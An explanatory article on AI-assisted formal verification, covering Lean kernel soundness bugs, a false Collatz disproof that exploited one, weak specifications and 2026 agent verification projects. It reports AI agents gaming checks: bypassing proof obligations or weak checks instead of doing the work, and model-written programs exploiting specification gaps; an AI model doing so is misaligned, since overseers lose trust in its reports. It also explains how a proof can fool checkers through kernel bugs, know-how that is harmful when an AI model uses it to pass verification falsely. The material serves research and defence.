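Unfinished proofs are the easiest of these to check for. Lean's keyword `sorry` makes the system accept a statement without proof, and Dafny's `assume` does much the same. Programmers use them as placeholders while they work on something else, but a theorem that depends on one is unproved until somebody supplies the missing proof. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, and this list reveals any reliance on `sorry`, even in an imported file.

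The boundary is harder to check because it can include a lot of ordinary code. Fuzzing the proved version of zlib found two bugs, both outside the verified code, according to samsclass.info (2026).

The proof's author isn't on the list. Neither are the invariants or any tool that helped to find the proof.

### The false disproof of July 2026

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, made with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a slightly outdated version of nanoda, the main independent checker, accepted it. But the proof was invalid because it exploited a bug in the kernel. Kumar knew this and, according to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, used the proof to promote his company, whose product relies on a checker that is itself verified.

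The bug involved nested types, as Leonardo de Moura explained in a postmortem that skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. For example, each node of a tree can contain a list of smaller trees, so the definition of a tree refers to itself through the type "list of trees". To handle such a definition, the kernel replaces "list of trees" with an auxiliary type that it builds, and then checks the auxiliary type.

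Sometimes the inner type takes an argument that none of its contents use. The kernel drops that argument when it builds the auxiliary type, so it never checked it. Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, which the developers added afterwards to test every checker for the bug, shows what an attacker could put there. The argument is an expression that takes a value of one record type and reads a field from it as though the value had an unrelated type. This lets the proof reach a contradiction, from which it can prove anything, so Kumar's disproof needed no number theory.

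Lean normally checks such arguments before a definition reaches the kernel. The false proof bypassed that check by using a program to send the definition directly to the kernel. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short derivation of a contradiction and reported it. The developers had a fix ready an hour later.

Nanoda accepted the proof because of a different bug. It checked the argument that Lean's kernel skipped, but its older versions didn't check the name of the record type when an expression read a field. Kumar's proof used an expression that those versions would accept as the argument that Lean's kernel skipped. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug about a week before the Lean report. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but he couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report.

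De Moura replied that this was a mistake in the implementation and did not affect Lean's underlying theory. He also argued that independent checkers still work, because fooling both took two separate bugs, but that users need current versions of each. A missing check is much easier to fix than an inconsistent logic, though that is less reassuring to someone who has already accepted a false proof.

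A second checker is a good defence against accidental false proofs but a weaker one against deliberate ones. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual argument for having several kernels in different programming languages, which is that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. But somebody trying to fool two checkers can exploit a different bug in each, provided that a single proof can use both bugs, as Kumar's did.

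Checkers can also share a bug, like the 27 versions of one program that failed on the same inputs. Lean4lean, another checker for Lean proofs, also had the July bug because its developers copied that part of the design from the official kernel. Using several checkers still makes an attack harder, especially if their authors worked separately. Of the 19 programs in the results of Lean's new test, 15 now reject the faulty definition and two accept it, one of which is an old version of the official kernel.

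Other bugs came to light around the same time. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026. A malicious program could exploit it only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it could already cheat in simpler ways. The bug therefore posed no threat to people who used comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for proofs that may be dishonest. The Collatz bug was worse in this respect because it worked even against comparator, according to Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026.

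The next full version followed on 10 August with a dozen changes to make the kernel safer. Lean's release notes for that version (2026) class five of these as fixes for definite soundness bugs, which could let a false theorem through, and two of the five affected comparator. The new version still contained at least one more. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* explains that a proof could make the kernel generate a faulty rule of inference by exploiting collisions between hashes, the short codes that the kernel uses to compare expressions quickly. Checkers that derived the rule independently of the kernel rejected the proof.

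Machine Logic points out that people have found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, not just Lean. A more thorough remedy is to verify the checker itself. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) has begun to do this for parts of Lean's kernel and has already uncovered one soundness bug. Verifying the checker can't remove the need for trust entirely, because some other checker has to accept the proof about it, and the logic has to be consistent.

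Engineers trying in good faith to verify a program are unlikely to be misled by any of these bugs. They would have to stumble on a definition that bypassed the normal checks, or on colliding hashes, and then derive a contradiction without noticing. The risk is greater when a model gets credit whenever the checker accepts its proof, because exploiting a bug in the checker then works as well as finding a proof. Models have already helped people find such bugs, so Kleppmann's argument that the checker will reject any nonsense a model invents needs to be qualified.

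People who have to judge a proof too long to read therefore check several things separately. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem, that he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean. Xataka reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any such claim eight days earlier:

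- Is the statement the right one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove exactly that statement?
- Does it exploit a bug in Lean?

Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got identical files. Comparator confirmed that it proved the intended statement, every kernel accepted it, and it relied only on the three standard axioms. The statement fits on one line and uses a definition that was already in Lean's shared mathematics library, not one written for the proof. Verified software can go through the same checks, but it is usually harder to confirm that the proof establishes the intended statement, because few programs have a one-line specification that somebody else wrote years earlier.

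### Where the proof meets ordinary code

Kernel bugs get attention because they threaten every proof at once, but in the verified systems that researchers have examined closely, the problems came from more ordinary parts of the trusted base. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reviewed and tested IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs in which several computers cooperate over a network. It found 16 bugs, many of them serious enough to crash servers or produce wrong results.

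The bugs were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools and the shim layer, which is the unverified code that connects the proved program to the operating system. None were found in the proved protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. The researchers had spent more than eight months looking specifically for protocol bugs, according to a passage from the paper that Faria (2017) quotes in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. Their failure to find any doesn't prove that there were none, but because they found 16 bugs in the surrounding parts, it is good evidence that the proofs prevented bugs in the protocols.

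An unverified shim can break the guarantee a proof provides even though the theorem remains true. Suppose the proof assumes that every message arrives whole, but the shim truncates messages beyond a certain length. The proved code will then act on incomplete messages, which the proof doesn't cover. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, explains more generally that when a system makes wrong assumptions about its unverified parts, bugs in those parts can break its guarantees.

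The notes also mention specifications that are too weak or too strong. For example, if a specification doesn't require a server to carry out each request at most once, a customer who gets no answer and tries again may pay twice, even though the program has a valid proof. The notes suggest testing the specification and the interfaces between verified and unverified code. A team with a proof can concentrate its tests there instead of spreading them over the whole program.

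A proof about C source code does not protect against a compiler that translates the code incorrectly, so the compiler is also part of the trusted base. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, and spent three years testing compilers with it. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong machine code for others.

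One of the compilers tested with Csmith was CompCert, whose developers had proved that the code it produces behaves like the source program. The proof didn't cover some parts of the compiler, such as the part that reads the source text. Csmith found faults in CompCert, but none in the middle end, the stage that transforms and optimizes the program between reading the source and writing machine code. Yang and colleagues, quoted in *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), call it striking that the middle-end bugs they found in all other compilers were absent from CompCert. This comparison is stronger evidence than CompCert's record alone would be, because the same tool found such bugs in the others.

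Another approach is to leave the compiler unverified and check its output each time. Fiat Cryptography, a verified tool whose code is in all the major web browsers, generates the arithmetic for secure connections. It originally produced C, which ordinary compilers then translated, so a compiler bug could still have broken the result. Its developers later combined it with CryptOpt, a program that searches for faster machine-level code by making random changes and timing the results. A separate checker must then prove that the fastest version computes the same function as the original. The developers proved the checker correct in Rocq, so neither the random search nor a C compiler has to be trusted any more. A language model could suggest the changes instead, and the checker would still reject any version it couldn't show to be equivalent.

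## How can a program be proved correct and still do the wrong thing?

A program with a valid proof can do the wrong thing if its specification omits something people wanted, even when the checker, the compiler and the hardware all work perfectly.

### Three attempts to specify sorting

An obvious first specification for a program that sorts a list of numbers is that no number in the output may be larger than the one after it. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list can be proved to meet this specification in one line, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The program would also pass Imperial College London's property-based test for sorting, which checks only the order.

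The second attempt also requires the output to be as long as the input. That rules out the empty list, but a program can still return all zeros. Given 3, 1, 2, it returns 0, 0, 0, which is in order and has the right length.

The third attempt requires the output to be a reordering of the input. In Dafny's notation:

```
method Sort(s: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
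  ensures multiset(r) == multiset(s)
```

The last line means that every value occurs exactly as often in the output as in the input, so the output is a reordering of the input. If the specification required only the same length and the same values, a program could turn 1, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 2. A separate clause about length is now unnecessary, since reordering a list doesn't change its length. Each input has exactly one sorted reordering, so a program that meets this specification must return the right answer.

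Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriScale*, give seven wrong sorting programs that a language model wrote to exploit gaps in specifications. The three attempts deal with them as follows:

| What the program returns | In order | In order, same length | In order, a reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| An empty list | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| Only the first number | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
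| The first number, repeated | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| All zeros | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| 0, 1, 2 and so on | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| The input, unchanged | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| The input, reversed | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

The last two programs show why the clause about order has to stay, because both return a reordering of the input.

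A specification amounts to a set of allowed input-output pairs. The intent is the set of pairs that the people who asked for the program would be happy with. A specification is faithful to the intent if the two sets are the same.

A specification is too weak if it allows an input-output pair that people don't want, as the first two attempts do, and too strong if it forbids one that they do want. For example, a specification that requires each number to be strictly smaller than the next forbids the right output for the list 2, 2. If the output must also be a reordering of the input, no output is allowed for that list. Without the reordering requirement, the specification is both too strong and too weak, because it also allows the empty list as the output for any input.

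A vacuous specification places no real constraint on the program. For example, a postcondition might require only that the output list's length be at least zero, which is true of every list. A precondition that is never true has the same effect, because the proof then covers no inputs.

A specification that is too strong is usually noticed early, because the proof fails and somebody has to find out why. But the quickest repair can hide the problem. If a programmer makes the "strictly increasing" version provable by adding a precondition that no number repeats, the proof no longer covers lists with repeats. A specification that is too weak doesn't make the proof fail, and even makes it easier.

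### How often verified programs miss the requirement

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that reports of how many programs "verified" run together three things that need separate measurements:

- acceptance, or whether the verifier accepts the proof
- binding, or whether the program's postcondition refers to the separate specification at all
- fidelity, or whether the specification captures what the user wanted

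They illustrate the difference with a program that should return the largest number in a list. Its specification file defines a condition called `MaxCorrect`. If the program has no postcondition, Dafny accepts it without using that condition, so the program passes on acceptance but fails on binding. If the postcondition uses `MaxCorrect`, but the definition only requires the result to be zero or more, the program can return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 and still pass on acceptance and binding, but it fails on fidelity.

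To measure acceptance and binding, researchers reproduced a 2025 system in which a language model writes a program in Dafny and a compiler translates it into Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to collect ten programs for each of 1,447 simple coding problems from three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Dafny accepts | Has a postcondition | Postcondition refers to the specification | Passes the benchmark's tests |
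|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% | 92.6% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% | 63.4% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.9% | 2.3% | 55.2% |

The two columns about postconditions give shares of the accepted programs, and the other two give shares of all programs. About nine in ten accepted programs had no postcondition, so for those Dafny had proved only the general properties it checks by default, such as termination. On LiveCodeBench, the hardest of the three, more than a third of all programs had an accepted proof but failed the tests.

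The model was following its instructions, since the original system's prompt shows an example with no postcondition and with a few sample tests, which Dafny assumes to hold during the proof and checks only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues therefore criticize the practice of judging such a system by its acceptance rate, rather than the system itself. They also warn that the binding check is crude. It fails a program whose postcondition states directly that the result is twice the input, because that postcondition refers to nothing in the specification file, and it passes a program whose postcondition refers to a condition that is always true. So not all of the roughly 98% of accepted programs that failed the check had vacuous specifications, though the finding that most had no postcondition is firmer.

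They measured fidelity with a different system of their own, VCG, which translates Dafny into Rust and rejects any component that fails the binding check. On one benchmark, 1,080 of 2,080 attempts produced fully verified programs, but 124 of those programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests. On another, 1,545 of 6,870 attempts produced fully verified programs, and 229 of those (14.8%) failed. Some failures could have come from the translation or from faulty tests, so these rates measure bad specifications only indirectly.

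The second benchmark also checks the specification directly. It turns the postcondition into a runnable test, which must accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones, and it compares the precondition with a reference. Of the 1,316 programs that were fully verified and passed the hidden tests, only 535 (41%) passed all the benchmark's checks. A weak specification does no harm while the program is correct, but the proof gives little protection if an agent later rewrites the program, because a wrong version could also have a valid proof.

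The rates for binding and fidelity come from different systems, languages and problems, so multiplying them would be meaningless. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, measured acceptance and fidelity on the same programs. They gave four models 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python. For each problem, the model wrote a specification from an English description, then had to write a program that a verifier would accept as meeting it. The researchers had listed by hand what each specification should require, and a solver checked whether the model's version covered every item. A precondition earned credit only if it was no more restrictive than the researchers', so a model couldn't succeed by excluding difficult inputs.

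On average, 71% of the programs verified, but only about 44% both verified and had a specification that covered the whole requirement. Claude Sonnet 5 did best on the combined measure, with about 60%. The models could then use the verifier's error messages to revise programs that had failed, without changing the specifications. This raised the share that verified from 71% to 80%, but the share that also had a complete specification rose only from 44% to 47%, because most of the newly verified programs had incomplete specifications.

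Asking the models to write their specifications more carefully improved coverage in every case, but sometimes fewer programs were verified. Kimi-K2.7-Code verified 91 of 100 Rust programs against its first specifications and only 60 against its more careful ones, and the number that fully succeeded fell from 57 to 43. But demanding specifications are not always harder to satisfy, since the models got more programs verified in nearly every comparison when the researchers supplied their own complete specifications. The models' careful specifications may have been awkwardly written as well as stricter.

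### When the specification is supplied

In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) examined how far models change a specification someone else wrote. VeriFast is a verifier for C and other languages that tracks which parts of memory each function may use. The researchers prepared three versions of each of 303 C functions. The first described the intended behaviour in English comments, the second gave formal preconditions and postconditions, and the third added other formal details needed for the proof. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o each had one attempt at each version. VeriFast accepted 855 of the 2,727 results, or 31.4%. The rate was 51% for simple functions and about 12% for those with loops or concurrency.

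The researchers repaired 354 of the rejected results by hand and classified 1,652 errors. Of these, 23% were mistakes of syntax or type. In another 71%, the model's reasoning was logically acceptable but VeriFast needed more instructions, such as an explicit one to expand the definition of a data structure. Only 6% were errors of logic. These models are now old and could not respond to the verifier's messages, so current agents should do much better. The failures were also harmless, because VeriFast rejected the results and nobody would have relied on them.

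A weakened specification is more dangerous because the verifier may accept it. The researchers judged that 116 of the 2,727 results (4%) had weaker preconditions and postconditions than the original. The model weakened about one in eight specifications in the versions with English comments, but only two of 1,818 when the specification was already formal. The one in eight is a rough figure because the two people who classified each result often disagreed about the English versions, but their disagreements can't explain such a large difference.

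Keeping a formal specification intact also preserves any gaps in it. The study's main example is a function that adds a value to the end of a linked list. Its specification requires that both the list it receives and the list it returns have no cycles. A function that returned the list unchanged would satisfy that. The specification serves its purpose of ruling out memory errors, but "verified" here does not mean that the value gets added.

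### Testing a specification

People can test a specification before anyone has written the program. Lahiri describes two properties to test for. A specification is sound if it allows right outputs, and complete if it forbids wrong ones. Each test consists of an input, an output and the verdict that the specification ought to give. For the version of the sorting specification that requires only order and equal length, with the input 3, 1, 2, three tests could be:

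- The output 1, 2, 3 is right, so the specification should allow it. It does.
- The output 3, 1, 2 is wrong, so the specification should forbid it. It does, because 3 comes before 1.
- The output 0, 0, 0 is wrong, so the specification should forbid it. But no number is larger than the next, and the output has three numbers, as the input does. The specification allows it and fails the test.

The version that requires a reordering passes the third test, because 3 occurs once in the input and never in the output.

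The choice of wrong outputs matters a great deal, because the unsorted output in the second test would never have revealed the gap. One way to find good ones is to write deliberately faulty programs. This is mutation testing used to check the specification instead of the test suite. If a verifier can prove that the program returning zeros meets the specification, then the specification is too weak. Running the faulty program and checking its outputs against the specification takes less effort and often reveals the same weakness.

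Reading a specification is less reliable than testing it. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function that returns the elements two arrays share. It required the result to contain only elements found in both arrays, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an automated test showed that the empty list always satisfied it, because nothing required the shared elements to appear in the result. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" in one clause corrected this. The same evaluation found two more specifications that the reviewers had mislabelled and two with inconsistencies they had missed.

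Bai and colleagues built many such tests for VERINA, a benchmark of programming tasks in Lean. They had several models write specifications, then asked a more capable model to write programs that would satisfy each specification while doing the wrong thing. They ran these programs and kept every output that the specification allowed but that differed from the reference program's. This raised the average number of wrong outputs per task from about 13 to 1,114. They also added many more right outputs and invalid inputs. The expansion cost about $59 in model fees.

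GPT-5.5 scored highest of the eight models tested. On the original tests, 68.8% of its specifications were sound and complete, but on the expanded tests only 44.4% were. Its score for writing programs fell much less, from 96.8% to 86.2%. All eight models scored lower on the expanded tests, both for specifications and for programs. The method needs a reference program and a correct precondition, so it suits benchmarks better than new software. It also counts any output that differs from the reference program's as wrong, which is safe only for tasks with a single right answer.

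Random testing can find weak specifications with less preparation. Suppose a tool generates random lists of three whole numbers from 0 to 3 and tries them as outputs of the sorting program. Of the 64 possible lists, 20 are in order, but only one of those is correct for any given input of the same kind. The specification that requires only order and equal length therefore wrongly accepts 19 of the 64 lists, or 30%, and the chance that ten random lists include none of those 19 is about 3%. Random testing would be much less likely to find a gap that affects only one particular value.

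Feng and Sergey (2026), in *Proofs and Intuitions*, recommend property-based testing as a lightweight alternative to symbolic proofs for checking specifications that language models write in Lean. Their method detected weak specifications in about 10% of cases in leading benchmarks for verified code. Sergey points out in his announcement, *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, that people had written and published those specifications. Evidently, people write weak specifications too, and these also affect how we measure models.

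*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of verified code generation in Lean, compared specifications written by Claude with the benchmark's own. Among those that didn't match, 15 of Claude's were stronger than the reference, one was weaker and six were neither. The references tended to be too permissive, so a model could lose marks for writing a better specification.

Tests can also guide repairs to a specification. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriSpecGen, which splits a request into small requirements and records which requirement each test checks. For a function that finds the most frequent element in a list, the requirements are that the list isn't empty, that no other element occurs more often than the result, and that a stated rule settles ties. A specification without the rule for ties would allow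 either answer for the list 1, 2. The test for that case fails, the record shows which requirement it belongs to, and the model rewrites only the clause for that requirement. Once the specification passes every test, the model writes adversarial tests to try to break it.

The full system raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on VERINA from 59.0% to 86.6%. The model scored 72.2% when it only reviewed and revised its own specification, 73.8% with tests but without splitting the request into separate requirements, and 81.0% with everything except the adversarial tests. Splitting the request mattered much more for a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, which scored 29.3% unaided and 50.3% with the full system, but only 20.9% with tests and no separate requirements. Feedback that a specification was wrong didn't help this model much unless it also identified which part.

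The 86.6% score comes from VERINA's original tests, which Bai and colleagues found too lenient, so it would probably be lower on their expanded version. The system's own tests take their expected answers from a program written by a language model, so if that model misread the request, the tests can repeat the mistake.

In a keynote at the programming-languages conference PLDI, Kim (2026) suggests that developers try to prove each proposed property and also test it on the real system. A property that passes the tests but has no proof yet is a conjecture worth trying to prove.

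### What only the user can settle

All these methods compare a specification with something else: a reference program, a set of examples or a written request. Lahiri argues that only the user can really say whether a specification is right, and that automation is best used to reduce the user's part in checking it. He calls the task intent formalization, which means automatically translating people's informal intent into specifications that a machine can check. These can range from a few tests to a complete formal specification, depending on how reliable the software has to be.

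The main argument for checking a specification is that it may be the only practical way for people who don't read machine-written code to find out whether the code does what they meant. Writing a specification by hand is slow, but models can now produce useful drafts. In one experiment that Lahiri cites, postconditions written by language models caught one in eight real bugs in a large collection from Java projects.

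TiCoder, a system that Lahiri helped develop, needs only a little input from the user. It generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user what the result should be. For the request "find the shared elements from two lists", it asks whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, it discards the candidates that keep duplicates. In a small study on benchmark problems, 15 professional developers judged machine-written code correctly 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time with it. Lahiri acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to do the same for large systems, where generating enough alternative programs takes a lot of computation and most requests are to change existing code.

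The approach also depends on the candidates disagreeing. If they all handle a case in the same unwanted way, TiCoder won't ask about it. More generally, no tool can confirm a requirement that nobody has stated. Suppose a games company asks for a program that sorts its players by score. The company expects players with equal scores to stay in the order in which they reached them, but nobody thinks to say so. If the specification requires only that the output be a reordering of the input, sorted by score, tied players can appear in any order. A program that shuffles them can be proved correct and will pass every test based on that specification. A tool might detect that ties have more than one allowed order and ask about them, but someone at the company would still have to decide which order to require.

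## What happened when AI agents wrote software and proved it?

In 2026, several teams had AI agents write software and prove it, or prove software that people had written. The teams estimated that some of the proofs would have taken specialists months or years. The faults that the proofs missed were in behaviour that no specification described or in code that no proof covered.

### Security software in SPARK

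*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), by an employee of the German security company secunet, describes a collection of security software that agents wrote in SPARK and verified with its verifier, GNATprove. The collection includes encryption routines, several protocols for secure connections, a certificate authority and a client for the chat network Matrix, though some of the protocols are only prototypes. It has 77,700 lines of code, and GNATprove proved all 49,280 of its proof obligations. People wrote one component, a hash map with 5,039 obligations, so 44,241 come from the agents' code.

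An agent started from a published standard or a description in English. It wrote tests, then preconditions and postconditions, then the program with its loop invariants, and ran the tests and GNATprove. If a proof obligation failed, the agent had to decide whether the cause was a real bug, a missing condition, a weak invariant or a limit of the solver, and it tried the easiest repairs first. It worked from a file of advice on SPARK proofs, which it extended after each project. The human supervisor gave strategic hints, chose among the agent's proposals and reviewed its specifications, but wrote no code, conditions or proof steps.

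The automatic solvers failed to prove a few obligations, including one about rearranging an 8 × 8 grid of bits in the encryption code, so the agent proved these in Isabelle. Partway through, the project switched from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to save money, and Philipp saw no change in quality.

The 49,280 obligations combine two very different guarantees. A proof of functional correctness shows that a component computes what a mathematical model says it should. A proof that a component is free of run-time errors shows only that it never overflows, reads outside an array or uses a variable before giving it a value. An encryption routine that returned every message unencrypted could pass the second kind of proof. The components divide as follows:

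- GNATprove established functional correctness for the hash functions SHA-2 and SHA-3, the cipher AES, the key-exchange function X25519, the parsing code in the certificate authority, and the hash map that people wrote.
- It established only freedom from run-time errors for nearly everything else, including the protocols IKEv2, TLS 1.3 and SSH and the schemes designed to resist quantum computers. One of those schemes, LMS, also has a proof that a signature made with a fresh key passes verification.

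The published counts don't show how many obligations concern correct results. The cryptographic routines are in one library, which has 34,820 obligations and contains components of both kinds.

Proof was one of several checks, and each caught different faults:

| Check | What it caught |
|---|---|
| Proof | Overflows, reads outside arrays and uninitialised variables, plus wrong results where a mathematical model existed |
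| Known-answer tests, which compare outputs with published ones | An encoder that was right for only the smallest version of the scheme FrodoKEM |
| Interoperability tests, which connect the program to an independent one | SSH keys computed from the right values in the wrong order |
| Human review | Obligations that the agent had bypassed without proving them |

The entry for proof lists kinds of fault because Philipp gives no example of a specific bug that GNATprove rejected. The study therefore contains much more information about what proof missed than about what it caught.

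The FrodoKEM encoder packs a message into a series of numbers. The agent's code always packed two bits into each number, which is right for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. GNATprove had shown only that the encoder was free of run-time errors, so no proof obligation covered the number of bits. The code also matched the published test values for the smallest version.

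SSH computes each session key by hashing several values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. The first stage of a connection succeeded because it doesn't use these keys. The fault appeared at the first encrypted packet exchanged with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. Testing the agent's program against itself would not have revealed the mistake, because both copies would have computed the same wrong keys.

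A proof of functional correctness does not cover timing, and attackers can sometimes work out a secret key from small differences in how long a program takes. Philipp's system therefore ran two timing tools automatically and required the code to pass them, which gives evidence but not proof that the code is safe from these attacks. Agents in this and other projects sometimes tried to bypass weak checks instead of doing the work.

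Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less human time than verification by hand. The estimate comes from FrodoKEM alone. A junior developer needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to write a comparable version and prove it free of run-time errors. The agent's version took about six hours of supervision, which gives a ratio of 40. Including review and building the advice file lowers the ratio to about 20.

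Philipp calls this comparison illustrative. It involves one developer and one component, and the proof was the weaker kind. The SSH prototype, FrodoKEM and a second quantum-resistant scheme together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees.

### Translating a textbook

Philipp's agents wrote their own specifications, so somebody had to compare them with the published standards. Translating an existing program avoids much of that work, because the original already defines what the new one must do.

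*lf-lean*, published in February 2026 by the software verification company Theorem, presents a translation from Rocq to Lean of *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on formal reasoning about programs. Theorem's AI agents translated the book's 1,276 definitions and theorem statements, but not the proofs of the theorems. They also had to prove that each Lean version was equivalent to the original.

The process had four steps:

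- A tool called rocq-dove read the original and generated the theorem that any correct translation must satisfy.
- An agent wrote the Lean version, and another tool converted it back into Rocq, so that both versions were in the same language.
- The agent proved in Rocq that the two were equivalent.
- A grader rejected the result if the proof was invalid, proved a different theorem or relied on extra assumptions.

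People still had to define "equivalent" carefully. Two types of data count as equivalent if you can convert every value of one to the other and back without loss. Under that definition alone, any two true statements would be equivalent, and "true" would be an acceptable translation of "my C++ compiler is correct". Theorem prevented this by requiring the parts of a statement to correspond as well as the whole.

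Once settled, the definition applies to any program in Rocq, so people don't have to write a new specification for each one. Theorem argues that much other programming also preserves existing behaviour, such as making a program faster or reorganizing it. But a new feature has no original to compare with, and a faithful translation preserves any mistakes in the original.

The agents translated and proved 1,237 statements, or 97%, without help. Of the other 39, six were difficult and blocked the remaining 33. People completed those six in about 15 hours, and the agents then finished the rest. Theorem had to divide up the work for the agents because over 90% of the statements depend on earlier ones. When an agent had to translate a statement together with more than nine others that the statement depended on, it never succeeded. Theorem therefore supplied the finished translations of earlier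 statements and asked only for the new one.

Theorem claims a 350-fold speed-up by comparing the 15 hours with its estimate of how long people would have taken to write the equivalence proofs. It estimated about 2.5 person-years, based on a survey of earlier verification projects that found a median of 2,558 lines of verified code per person-year. That is roughly 5,000 working hours, or 330 to 350 times as long as the 15 hours, depending on the length of the working year. Theorem estimated that the translation itself would have taken people another three months.

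The result depends heavily on which lines are counted. The median is for lines of program, and applying it to the textbook's 6,000 lines of statements gives about 2.3 person-years, close to Theorem's figure. But Theorem's explanation applies the rate to the 215,000 lines of proof, which would give 84 person-years. The 15 hours also cover only the six difficult statements. They leave out the time Theorem's team spent building rocq-dove and getting the agents to work, so 350 is not the speed-up for the whole project. That time would matter less if the same tool were used to translate many other programs.

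Agents have since translated a larger program. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that several coding agents, working in parallel, ported the verified C compiler CompCert to Lean in six weeks.

### What fuzzing found around lean-zip

According to de Moura, lean-zip, the proved Lean version of zlib, is also a translation, and it passed the test suite in addition to having a round-trip proof. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an unusually direct outside check of lean-zip.

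In April 2026, a Claude agent attacked a copy of lean-zip. The experimenter had removed all theorems and documentation from the copy because the agent might give up if it learned that the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and made 105 million attempts to break the program. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two faults outside it.

One bug was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24 bytes, using the extra 24 for its own records. If *n* was the largest 64-bit number, the sum wrapped round to 23. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes and let the program read far more data into them. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this if it recorded a false, enormous size for its contents. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to then, and it is the same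 kind of mistake as the overflowing midpoint in binary search.

The other fault was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, which had no theorems. It tried to reserve as much memory as the size listed in the file, without checking that size, so a tiny file could crash the program. The ordinary `unzip` program first compares the listed size with the real size of the file.

The absence of memory errors in the rest of lean-zip is good evidence for writing such programs in Lean, but weaker evidence for the value of the compression theorem. Lean's type system prevents most memory errors even without a proof that decompression reverses compression. The theorem rules out a different fault, in which the program returns the wrong data without crashing, and a fuzzer that looks for crashes would miss it.

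None of these accounts reports how much time people spent on lean-zip. The blog post about the fuzzing says that ten agents built it, but *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, 2026) gives that number for a different project, a small programming language called Radix. Ten agents built Radix in a weekend and proved five compiler optimizations correct, and de Moura says he wrote none of the code.

### Proofs in the Monad blockchain

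Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, started with code and designs from its own engineers. Its *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes faults that engineers and AI agents found while trying to prove parts of the system correct.

Monad's computers agree on the order of transactions before executing them, using only the account balances from three blocks earlier. So that people can still pay their transaction fees, the system generally stops other spending from reducing an account below 10 MON, Monad's currency. The theorem to prove was that every accepted transaction can pay its fee when it executes. As of June 2026, a transaction that can't pay would halt the whole chain.

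An attempt to prove this in July 2025 exposed a mistake in the design before anyone implemented it. The rule checked only the account that sent a transaction. Bob could send a transaction that ran a program attached to Alice's account and emptied the account, so Alice couldn't pay for a transaction the system had already accepted. The proof took four person-weeks, mostly because agents were then poor at Rocq and people had to write it by hand. Category Labs expects that current agents could do more than 95% of the proof, but it hasn't measured this.

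Agents were already more useful by January 2026, when the company was considering letting users change the size of their reserve. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.2, worked out a safe version of this feature and proved it almost automatically. When engineers asked it for a counterexample to the company's own version, it found one on the first attempt.

These proofs covered the design but not the C++ code, which had a bug that crashed a computer on Monad's test network. Two features developed at the same time relied on incompatible assumptions about what reading an account's balance meant. The company later proved that the C++ function matches the design, and says that doing so earlier would have revealed the bug.

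A proof about another C++ function showed that the function read past the end of one array to reach the next. The program could appear to work because the two arrays were side by side in memory, but C++ forbids such a read and compilers may assume it never happens. A test could therefore pass with one compiler and fail with another. In a small example that the company compiled, a function overwrote a number with 0 in a similar way and then returned the old value, 123.

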